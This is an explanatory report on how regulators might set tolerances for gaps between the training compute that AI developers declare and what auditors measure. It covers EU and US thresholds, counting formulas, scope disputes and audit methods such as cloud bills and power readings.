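# Tolerance thresholds for discrepancies between declared and audited training compute

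## What developers declare and what a tolerance is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Writers sometimes confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the total for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

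Laws in the European Union and the United States attach duties to training compute, and the developer is nearly always the first to calculate it. The declared value is the figure that the developer reports to a regulator or the public. A regulator, a hired auditor or a research group may later calculate the same quantity, and their result is the audited value. The two will rarely match. The gap is the audited value divided by the declared value, so a gap of 1.3 means that the auditor found 30% more than the developer declared, and 0.8 means that the auditor found 20% less. A tolerance is the range of gaps that a regulator accepts without further action. A review trigger is the gap at which the regulator starts to ask questions, which does not mean that it has found a breach.

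### Why laws count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the practical case for compute as a legal measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it before releasing the model. Outside parties, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. The cost of compute is roughly proportional to the amount used, so a high threshold exempts small firms and applies to those that can afford compliance staff.

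There is also a statistical case for compute thresholds. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and model performance. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs are associated with lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. A high threshold therefore tends to capture the newest and most expensive models, the ones lawmakers worry about.

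The link is loose, though, and getting looser. After the main training run, developers add further stages that can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little compute. The research organisation Epoch AI makes this point in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and adds that the usual metrics miss other compute that matters for performance, such as that used in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one. A future model could fall far below a threshold and still outperform the models that the threshold was meant to catch. The California Legislature also found, in *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

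Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability and risk, and they make limited claims for it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, presents the thresholds as one of the best available ways to single out potentially risky models for closer scrutiny. An auditor can therefore infer very little about how capable or dangerous a model is from a 20% error in its compute figure. The error matters mostly for legal reasons, because a developer's duties depend on which side of a threshold the figure falls.

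### The thresholds, and what a developer hands over

The best-known threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. Its developer has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may argue that its model does not belong in this category despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may add a model that is below it.

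The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP. They came out on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose this figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large training set. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech, which stays outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP.

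The EU also sets a relative threshold. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The modifier therefore relies on the original developer's declared value to calculate its own threshold. If the developer declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP but the true total is 3.9 × 10^24, the modifier will think its threshold is 1.0 × 10^24 when it is really 1.3 × 10^24.

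In the United States, the usual compute threshold is 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers models whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review, and a state department must review the definitions every year. Commentators usually give the same threshold for New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models.

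Any of these thresholds could change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's upper threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A tolerance expressed as a ratio would not need to change if the threshold did.

An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the compute estimate and the method behind it, including any approximations, as required contents of the notification. Developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see this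 documentation.

Some declared values are therefore forecasts. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows enough to notify once it commits its chips to the main training run, shortly before the run begins. An auditor who arrives after the run can work from its logs. If the developer trained for three weeks longer than planned, an honest forecast will differ from an accurate measurement.

### Two formulas

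The Commission describes two ways to arrive at a figure. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is their peak speed in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for language models. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

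In the annex to its guidelines the European Commission works through an image generator that it calls Model B. The model's published description gives 200,000 GPU hours on A100 chips. (A GPU is the type of processor that most developers use for training.) That figure is already the number of chips multiplied by the hours, so N · L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission takes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

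C = 7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds the compute estimate for Model B to 10^23 FLOP, which is also its threshold. The GPU hours come from the developer, but the 50% utilisation is an assumption. At 60% utilisation, Model B would have taken 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, at 40% about 8.6 × 10^22, and at 20% 4.3 × 10^22. Whether the model is above the threshold therefore depends on utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess.

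The second approach starts from the model's design. The Commission calls it architecture-based, and for large language models of the common dense transformer type, in which every parameter takes part in every step, it gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut their text. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, the forward pass, which costs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six.

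The Commission's Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This calculation does not require a utilisation figure or knowledge of the chips, but it does require the parameter count and the size of the training set, which developers may regard as trade secrets. It leaves out the extra computation for long inputs, which is negligible when the model is large relative to the length of its input. Where a model activates only some of its parameters at each step, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones.

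They also recommended that developers report both estimates, and their draft guidance proposed taking the harmonic mean as the final figure. The harmonic mean of 1.0 and 2.0 is 1.33, while the ordinary average is 1.5, so this method gives a figure closer to the lower estimate. The Commission's guidelines instead require only one method, which the developer chooses.

### The 30% rule

Under paragraph 123 of the European Commission's guidelines, developers may use any method as long as the result is, in their own best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, for instance when a developer has to estimate before training is complete. It also expects developers to document their assumptions, including the method, and the associated uncertainties.

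The word "overall" means that the 30% has to cover every source of error together. A developer that knows its chips and hours exactly, but knows only that its utilisation is in the usual range of 20% to 60%, cannot satisfy the condition, because no single figure lies within 30% of both ends. In effect, a developer that uses the hardware formula has to measure its utilisation, or at least have a well-founded forecast of it.

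The percentage applies to the reported estimate, so if a developer reports R, the true total should lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. The reported figure may therefore be as much as 23% below the true total or 43% above it. The rule allows more overstatement than understatement, which suits a regulator, although nothing in the annex indicates that the Commission intended this.

The test is also partly subjective because it depends on what the developer judged at the time, so an estimate that later turns out to be 50% too low is not automatically a failure to comply. The Commission attaches no probability to the 30% margin. The annex does not specify whether errors should never exceed 30% or should stay within it, say, 95% of the time.

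The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses a much smaller figure. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. This allowance is for leaving minor operations out of the count, so it is not a stricter version of the EU rule. A developer could stay within it while being far more uncertain about its utilisation.

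The 30% rule contains no instruction to auditors. It compares a developer's estimate with the true total, which nobody observes directly. An auditor can only compare it with another estimate, which has its own error. Suppose the true total is 1.3 times the declared value, just inside the margin, and the auditor overestimates the true total by 30%. The auditor's estimate is then 1.69 times the declared value (1.3 × 1.3), although both parties came within 30% of the true total. An auditor who treated every ratio above 1.3 as a violation would therefore be applying a different rule from the Commission's.

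The Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and practice change. It had not replaced them as of May 2026, when its publication page still gave the date as 18 July 2025 and listed no amended version. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of that month, lists changes to deadlines, prohibited uses, machinery and the handling of personal data, none of which concerns the counting of compute, and still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the guidelines themselves bear the 2025 date.

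No AI law appears to set an audit tolerance. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues come closest to proposing a tolerance. They wrote that any system for measuring compute would have to acknowledge that its figures are approximations, for example through "an allowed margin of error", but they did not say how large the margin should be. In their chapter on verification, they suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate with its parameter-based one and treating a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They also report that the two methods can differ by a factor of 2 even when the developer is honest. They give no rule for mismatches between twofold and tenfold, and both figures concern two estimates from the same developer, which differs somewhat from an auditor's situation.

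### Four different numbers

Tolerances are hard to discuss partly because people use one percentage for several purposes. The 30% in the guidelines limits how uncertain a developer may be about its own figure, and a developer can comply with it without an auditor.

The review trigger is a threshold on the difference between the developer's compute estimate and the auditor's. How large it should be depends on how much honest estimates vary, including the auditor's, and on how many needless reviews a regulator is willing to open. Developers and auditors may also disagree about which operations to count, so either the trigger must allow for that disagreement or the parties must settle it beforehand.

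The size of gap that counts as a breach is a separate question, and the EU may have no fixed number for it. The accuracy rule depends on the developer's best judgement, so even a large gap is only evidence of a breach. A developer with a gap of 2 and a documented, reasonable method could be in a better position than one with a gap of 1.4 whose records show that it knew the declared value was too low.

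The last number, the distance from a legal threshold, is the threshold divided by the declared value. If the gap is larger than the distance, the audited value is above the threshold. The Commission's Model A, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, has a distance of 1.33 from the threshold of 10^23, so a gap of 1.3 would leave its audited value just below the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to three invented developers and the EU's upper threshold of 10^25.

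| Developer | Declared value (FLOP) | Audited value (FLOP) | Gap | Distance | Effect on the model's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.0 | 5.0 | None: below the threshold on both figures |
| B | 8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 1.25 | Moves above the threshold |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2.0 | 0.25 | None: above the threshold on both figures |

Developer A made the worst estimate, and the figure in its technical documentation is wrong by a factor of three, but A owes no additional duties. Developer B may have fully complied with the accuracy rule. Any developer that declares a value between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could be in the same position as B, because a true total 30% higher would exceed 10^25. A regulator that ranked these three cases by the size of the gap would examine A first and B last, although B's is the only case in which the audit changes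 the developer's duties.

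## Why two honest counts of one training run differ

A gap of 1.3 can arise without anyone making a mistake. The developer and the auditor may have included different operations in the total, counted the same operations by different methods, or counted at different stages of the project. Disagreements about what to include can produce by far the largest gaps, some more than tenfold.

### Which operations belong in the total

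The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For most general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To check a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a developer must instead count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. A developer that spends 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 1.8 × 10^24 on generating some of the training text with a second model can correctly report 7.2 × 10^24 under the first definition and 9 × 10^24 under the second, which is 25% higher.

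The extra 1.8 × 10^24 in this example went to generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. The Commission's cumulative total includes the forward passes that generate such data, unless the data is publicly accessible, and it includes samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Generating the samples can therefore take more compute than training on the ones kept. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the generating model is as large as the trained one, producing ten tokens for every one kept takes 20 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on the kept token. If such text makes up a tenth of the training data, generating it adds a third to the total. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took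 about 25% of the compute used for pre-training, the main run on general text, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more specialised data, also counts toward training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben et al.) estimates that one fine-tuning stage for Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the main run. Reasoning models need much more compute after pre-training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, and Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. An auditor who left out these stages would undercount by about 1% for Llama and 17% for R1-Zero.

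The Commission also lists compute that developers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour)
- exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data
- the training of reward models, which are separate models that score answers
- the training of the larger parent model in distillation
- recomputation of activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, to save memory

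Excluding a parent model's training can greatly reduce the count. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, needed only 3% of the compute used to train the original BERT, according to Epoch AI. An auditor who added BERT's training to DistilBERT's would get a total about 34 times as large. The Commission's list excludes the parent's training, but it does not mention the forward passes that the parent makes while the small model learns from its outputs. These seem to fit the general rule, because they contribute to the small model's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues would count them. If the parent is ten times the size of the small model and processes every training token, its forward passes take 20 operations per token for each of the small model's parameters, in addition to the usual 6, which multiplies the total by 4.3.

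Counts can also differ when a developer combines models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts at each step. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models mostly reuses their existing capabilities. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining models in this way. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

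The most extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. They count both, because the games depend on the current state of the model and would be little use for training another model. Counting only the parameter updates would give a total about 540 times smaller. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language model developers have begun to use similar methods.

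### Recomputation

During the forward pass, a model produces activations that are used again in the backward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them later. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 1.33 times as many.

Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and attributes the difference to recomputation. Under the Commission's rules, 10^25 is the right figure, which puts the model at the EU threshold but not above it. An auditor who worked from the chips' activity would place it well above. Neither has miscounted, but the auditor should still ask about the difference, because one full repeat of the forward pass would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25. The other 1.7 × 10^24 must have gone on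 repeating parts of the model more than once or on something else.

Recomputation can also be much cheaper. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOPs, which one forward and one backward pass require, from hardware FLOPs, which include the repeated work. Its method repeats only part of the attention calculation, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, and the ratio of hardware to model FLOPs is then approximately

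1 + s / 6h

where s is the length of the input in tokens and h is the width of the model, the number of values it uses to represent each token. If the input length is half the width, recomputation adds about 8%. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of recomputation the developer used before deciding whether a gap is plausible.

### Counting capability or counting effort

The Frontier Model Forum treats training compute as a proxy for capability and bases its exclusions on that. It excludes recomputation because repeating a calculation to save memory does not make the model more capable, and discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. When a product combines several models, the Forum adds up their compute only if the developer has trained them together at some point, so it counts a chatbot and its separately trained safety filter as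 two models.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count nearly everything the developer spends on the project, including discarded versions, data preparation and the training of parent models. They argue that the Forum's exclusions are loopholes because developers can move work into exempt activities. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned. A developer could leave FLOP out of a compute count in the same way.

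Casper and colleagues make two main exceptions. A developer may leave out the compute behind open models and datasets it obtains free from others, since nobody can reliably trace it. Regulators might still count the compute behind anything the same developer released recently, such as in the previous six months. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such condition, so on a literal reading a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it had generated.

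The other exception is for work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues do not want an accounting rule to discourage that work, but they would require an auditable justification for each exemption. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also improve capabilities and the two are hard to separate. Under the Commission's rules, this fine-tuning counts because it updates the model's parameters.

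The Forum's members have an obvious interest in a lower count. Casper and colleagues, who describe the Forum as representing industry interests, themselves have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Schreier works there, and the institute funds the other two authors. But support for a narrow count extends beyond the developers. Erben and colleagues leave out discarded versions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also leaves them out, partly because developers seldom report how much compute those runs used. The Commission agrees with the Forum on recomputation and on most failed experiments, but is closer to Casper and colleagues on private synthetic data.

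Casper and colleagues have the better argument about incentives, but their rule is not clearly easier to audit. Under the Forum's rule, an auditor who starts from chip records must find and subtract the exempt work, usually with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues would instead have the auditor decide which experiments belonged to which model, and they concede that basic research shared between projects will remain a grey area.

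### What counts as one operation

Two people can agree on what to include and still count it differently. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts this as two FLOP, which matches how manufacturers state peak speeds. Some counting software counts it as one, which halves the total.

*ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on training models to understand text, assumes in its compute figures that the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass. The usual formula assumes twice as many, because the backward pass computes both how to change each layer's parameters and what error to pass back to the layer before. ELECTRA therefore counts four operations per parameter and token instead of six. An auditor using the usual formula would get a total 1.5 times as large, the same ratio as in the recomputation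 example, and could not tell from the totals alone which of the two causes was responsible.

Two counts can also differ because they use different peak speeds. NVIDIA lists the H100 chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. An auditor who applied the FP8 figure to a BF16 run would double the total. When a chip runs jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

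### Llama 3.1 405B counted several ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to compare the methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes the model as a dense transformer, so the formula 6 · P · D needs no correction for inactive parameters. With 405 billion parameters (P) and about 15.6 trillion tokens (D), the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training alone.

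The simple formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count that includes the omitted part comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, 7% more than the simple formula gives. In an example, NVIDIA gives a figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens take 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP. This is slightly higher than the count by Erben and colleagues, even though it ignores the long passages. A possible reason is that some people count the whole attention calculation, while others leave out the nearly half that is unnecessary because each token draws only on earlier tokens.

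The hardware-based count uses Meta's figure of 30.84 million H100 hours for this model and its reported utilisation, which ranged from 38% to 43% depending on the stage of training. At 40%:

C = 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.39 × 10^25 FLOP

The table takes 3.8 × 10^25 as the declared value. The last two rows contain deliberate errors.

| Method | Total (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
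| Simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.00 |
| Detailed count, Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 | 1.07 |
| Detailed count, from NVIDIA's figure | 4.13 × 10^25 | 1.09 |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 4.17 × 10^25 | 1.10 |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 4.39 × 10^25 | 1.16 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | 4.72 × 10^25 | 1.24 |
| Hardware, 40%, with the hours of all three Llama 3.1 models | 5.60 × 10^25 | 1.47 |
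| Hardware, 40%, with the FP8 peak speed | 8.79 × 10^25 | 2.31 |

It is easy to mistake a model family's total GPU hours for those of one model. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported 39.3 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, but that is Meta's total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1.

The hardware count is higher than the others partly because of how developers calculate utilisation. NVIDIA divides the number of operations the model requires in a training step by the number the chips could have performed in that time at peak speed. Multiplying this utilisation by peak speed and the recorded chip-hours therefore overstates the operation count when those hours include time the chips did not spend on ordinary training steps. At 40% utilisation, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP would take 28.5 million chip-hours. The other 2.3 million recorded chip-hours could have gone on restarts, idle chips or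 fine-tuning, but an auditor who applies 40% to every recorded hour counts them as productive pre-training.

All the alternatives in the table are higher than the declared value. If this is typical, a tolerance that extends equally far above and below a gap of 1 will raise more false alarms on the upper side. But Llama 3.1 405B is only one model, and an unusually well documented one.

### The factor of 2

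The two methods' results can differ more when some of the inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues give a factor of 2 as the maximum difference, a figure that comes from Epoch AI. In an appendix, Epoch's researchers applied both methods to a few models and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7. They say in a footnote that the estimates tend to fall within a factor of 2 of each other, but they compared too few models to establish a maximum.

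Erben and colleagues also make a larger comparison, of 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. These figures are inconsistent with a maximum of 2. If every ratio of the higher estimate to the lower one were between 1 and 2, and the average were 1.4, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.5. At least one pair must have differed by more than a factor of 2, so an auditor should treat a factor of 2 as a large but possible gap between honest estimates.

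In their main text, Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the difference by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), although their draft guidance uses the harmonic mean. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower one. They round this 18% gap up to 20% and use it as a cut-off. Developers need not track in detail techniques that together account for less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. Erben and colleagues point out that legal thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, but a small difference can still matter to a developer just below one.

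### Counts made before the training ends

The error in an honest forecast of training compute depends partly on the method. Suppose a developer books 16,384 H100s for 78 days and expects 43% utilisation. Its hardware-based forecast is 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If utilisation is actually 38% and the run ends on schedule, the true total is 12% lower. A forecast based on parameters and tokens avoids this error as long as the developer trains on all the planned data, because lower utilisation makes the run longer without changing the number of operations the model needs.

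Hardware failures seem to matter little. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by 1%. Changes of plan matter more, since training on 20% more text raises the total by 20% whichever counting method the developer used.

The later stages of training are probably the hardest to predict. Epoch AI found that the compute for reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, far faster than the compute for pre-training. If a developer plans to use a fifth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training and then doubles that amount, the total rises from 1.2 to 1.4 times the pre-training compute, an increase of about 17%. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator before training, send details when training is complete, and report again once the model is final.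 An auditor could then use the final figure and avoid mistaking a change of plan for a counting error.

### What a common definition would settle

Most of the large gaps would disappear if developers and auditors used the same rules for what to include and how to count an operation. Their counts would no longer differ by a factor of 34 over whether to include a parent model's compute, or by a factor of 2 over whether a multiplication and an addition count as one operation or two. Prescribing a detailed formula would also remove most of the 7% to 9% gap between the simple and detailed counts for Llama.

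The list would need regular updates, because developers keep inventing techniques that nobody has classified. For this reason, the European Commission considers a precise and exhaustive list unfeasible. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate entire training environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Existing rules for counting synthetic data do not neatly cover these environments.

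Some disagreements about scope would become measurement problems. A rule may exclude reward models, but if a reward model shares chips with the main model, the chip records will not show how much of the work to subtract. Erben and colleagues note that developers cannot currently measure a chip's utilisation separately for each program running on it. Developers would have to either estimate the exempt work's share or run it on separate chips, which could slow down training.

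Even with an agreed definition, an auditor would not know a run's utilisation if the developer never recorded it, or how many of the recorded hours were productive. For Llama 3.1 405B, hardware counts that use Meta's own figures are still 3% to 16% above the detailed count by Erben and colleagues. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish "tolerable error margins" for such estimates, but do not propose a number. They also want developers to submit itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption. If those reports listed the compute for every stage, an auditor could recalculate the declared value under the agreed rules before comparing it with the audited one. The tolerance, which is meant for measurement error, would then not have to cover differences over whether to count a parent model or a discarded run.

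## How accurately an outside auditor can measure a training run

Once a developer and an auditor agree on what to count, any remaining gap between their figures is measurement error. Its size depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see, which can range from documents the developer already keeps to copies of the model saved during training. More access does not always mean a smaller error, because some methods estimate the size of one run while others show only how large a run could have been. Few of these methods have a tested margin of error.

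### Recalculating from documents

An auditor with the developer's technical documentation can estimate a training run's compute by repeating the architecture-based calculation. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also suggest re-running parts of the program while a software profiler or the chip's counters record the operations. They give no error figure for either approach.

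A profiler calculates compute from the shapes of the matrices that a model multiplies. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m·k·n multiplications and about as many additions, so the profiler adds 2·m·k·n FLOP to its total. If every training step multiplies matrices of the same shapes, the auditor can profile one step and multiply by the number of steps. Two auditors who follow the same counting rules will get the same total.

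The arithmetic adds very little error. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 are rounded, so its 405 billion parameters could be anything between 404.5 and 405.5 billion, and its 15.6 trillion tokens anything between 15.55 and 15.65 trillion. Together, these roundings change the compute estimate by less than 0.5%. The choice between a simple and a detailed formula changes it by 7% to 9% for this model.

The largest risk is that the documents are wrong. If they leave out a fifth of the training text, every compute figure recalculated from them will be about 20% too low, and a second auditor who uses the same documents will repeat the error.

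### Cloud bills

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud providers already record which rented chips a developer used and for how long, because they need this for billing. Developers would find these records very hard to falsify, and an auditor can use them without seeing any code or data.

The bills only show how much a customer could have computed. The customer may have used the chips for one large training run, for ten small ones or to serve a finished model to the public. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer with 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed, that comes to

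60,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Heim and colleagues assume 34% utilisation and equate this with a run of 10^26 operations, although 34% of the peak total is about 1.6 × 10^26. Across the usual utilisation range of 20% to 60%, the same bill could correspond to between 9.2 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the usual American threshold of 10^26.

Only the total calculated at peak speed is an upper limit, because an efficient developer can exceed an estimate that assumes 34% utilisation. The auditor also has to use the peak speed of the fastest number format the developer might have chosen, which doubles the limit for the H100 to 9.2 × 10^26.

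An auditor can still use an upper limit to clear a developer. If the chips covered by the bills could have performed at most 8 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed, they cannot have carried out a run above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But at 40% utilisation the limit is 2.5 times the true total, so an auditor can use bills to clear only developers whose true total is below about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Bills are little help for developers just under the threshold, where an audit matters most.

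The limit also applies to only one provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, notes that billing records do not cover a developer's own chips or add up usage across several cloud companies. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so they may have no independent bill.

Providers often have more detailed records, such as how busy each chip was and how much data it exchanged with others. An auditor can use these to measure utilisation instead of assuming it, and to help separate training from other work. In one set of tests, software identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer, and that real workloads vary more than those in the tests. The H100 also has counters for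 the operations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's control software.

Heim and colleagues based their proposal on US Executive Order 14110, which called on cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. The US government revoked the order in January 2025.

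### Energy and power readings

Chips draw more power when they are calculating, so an auditor can estimate the number of operations from electricity readings. Baker and colleagues express the idea as an integral, which in simplified notation is

C = ∫ P(t) · η(t) dt

P is the power in watts at time t, and η is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. Power is easy to measure, but η is not, because a chip also spends energy on moving data and loses some as leakage, and because η changes with the number format, the clock speed and the cooling. Meta found that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

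Accuracy also depends on where the meter is placed. A few standard meters can measure the energy used by an entire data centre, but the auditor must then subtract the energy used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Metering each chip avoids these subtractions but may require redesigning thousands of servers.

In 2026 a researcher tested how accurately training compute can be estimated from power readings, using two NVIDIA V100 chips connected by a fast link. The estimator had no access to the code, but received both chips' power draw, the share of time their memory was active and the amount of data they exchanged. In each simulated training job, a script built a small transformer and trained it on random tokens. The researcher tried 91 configurations, varying model width, depth and input length, and kept the 88 in which both chips were active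 at least 80% of the time. Each of these ran ten times. A profiler measured the true compute totals.

The first estimator subtracted the energy that had not gone into calculation and divided the rest by the energy cost of one operation:

C = (E − a·M − b·N − p·t) / e

E is the energy used above the idle level, M is the data moved to and from memory, N is the data exchanged between the chips, and t is the duration. The constants are a and b, the energy needed to move data; p, a fixed overhead; and e, the energy per operation. The researcher fitted the constants on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested the formula on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

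| Estimator | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and chip-to-chip traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

The two extra signals made the formula slightly worse, possibly because the memory reading shows how often the memory was active and only indirectly how much data moved. The neural network had two layers of 32 units and used all three signals, along with the duration and several ratios between them. Its lower error therefore does not show that power readings alone are enough. The network also narrowly missed the researcher's goal of a median error below 10%.

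The three-signal formula was off by more than 20% for many configurations. Deliberately altering the workloads raised the median error to about 25%, and the largest under-count was 41%.

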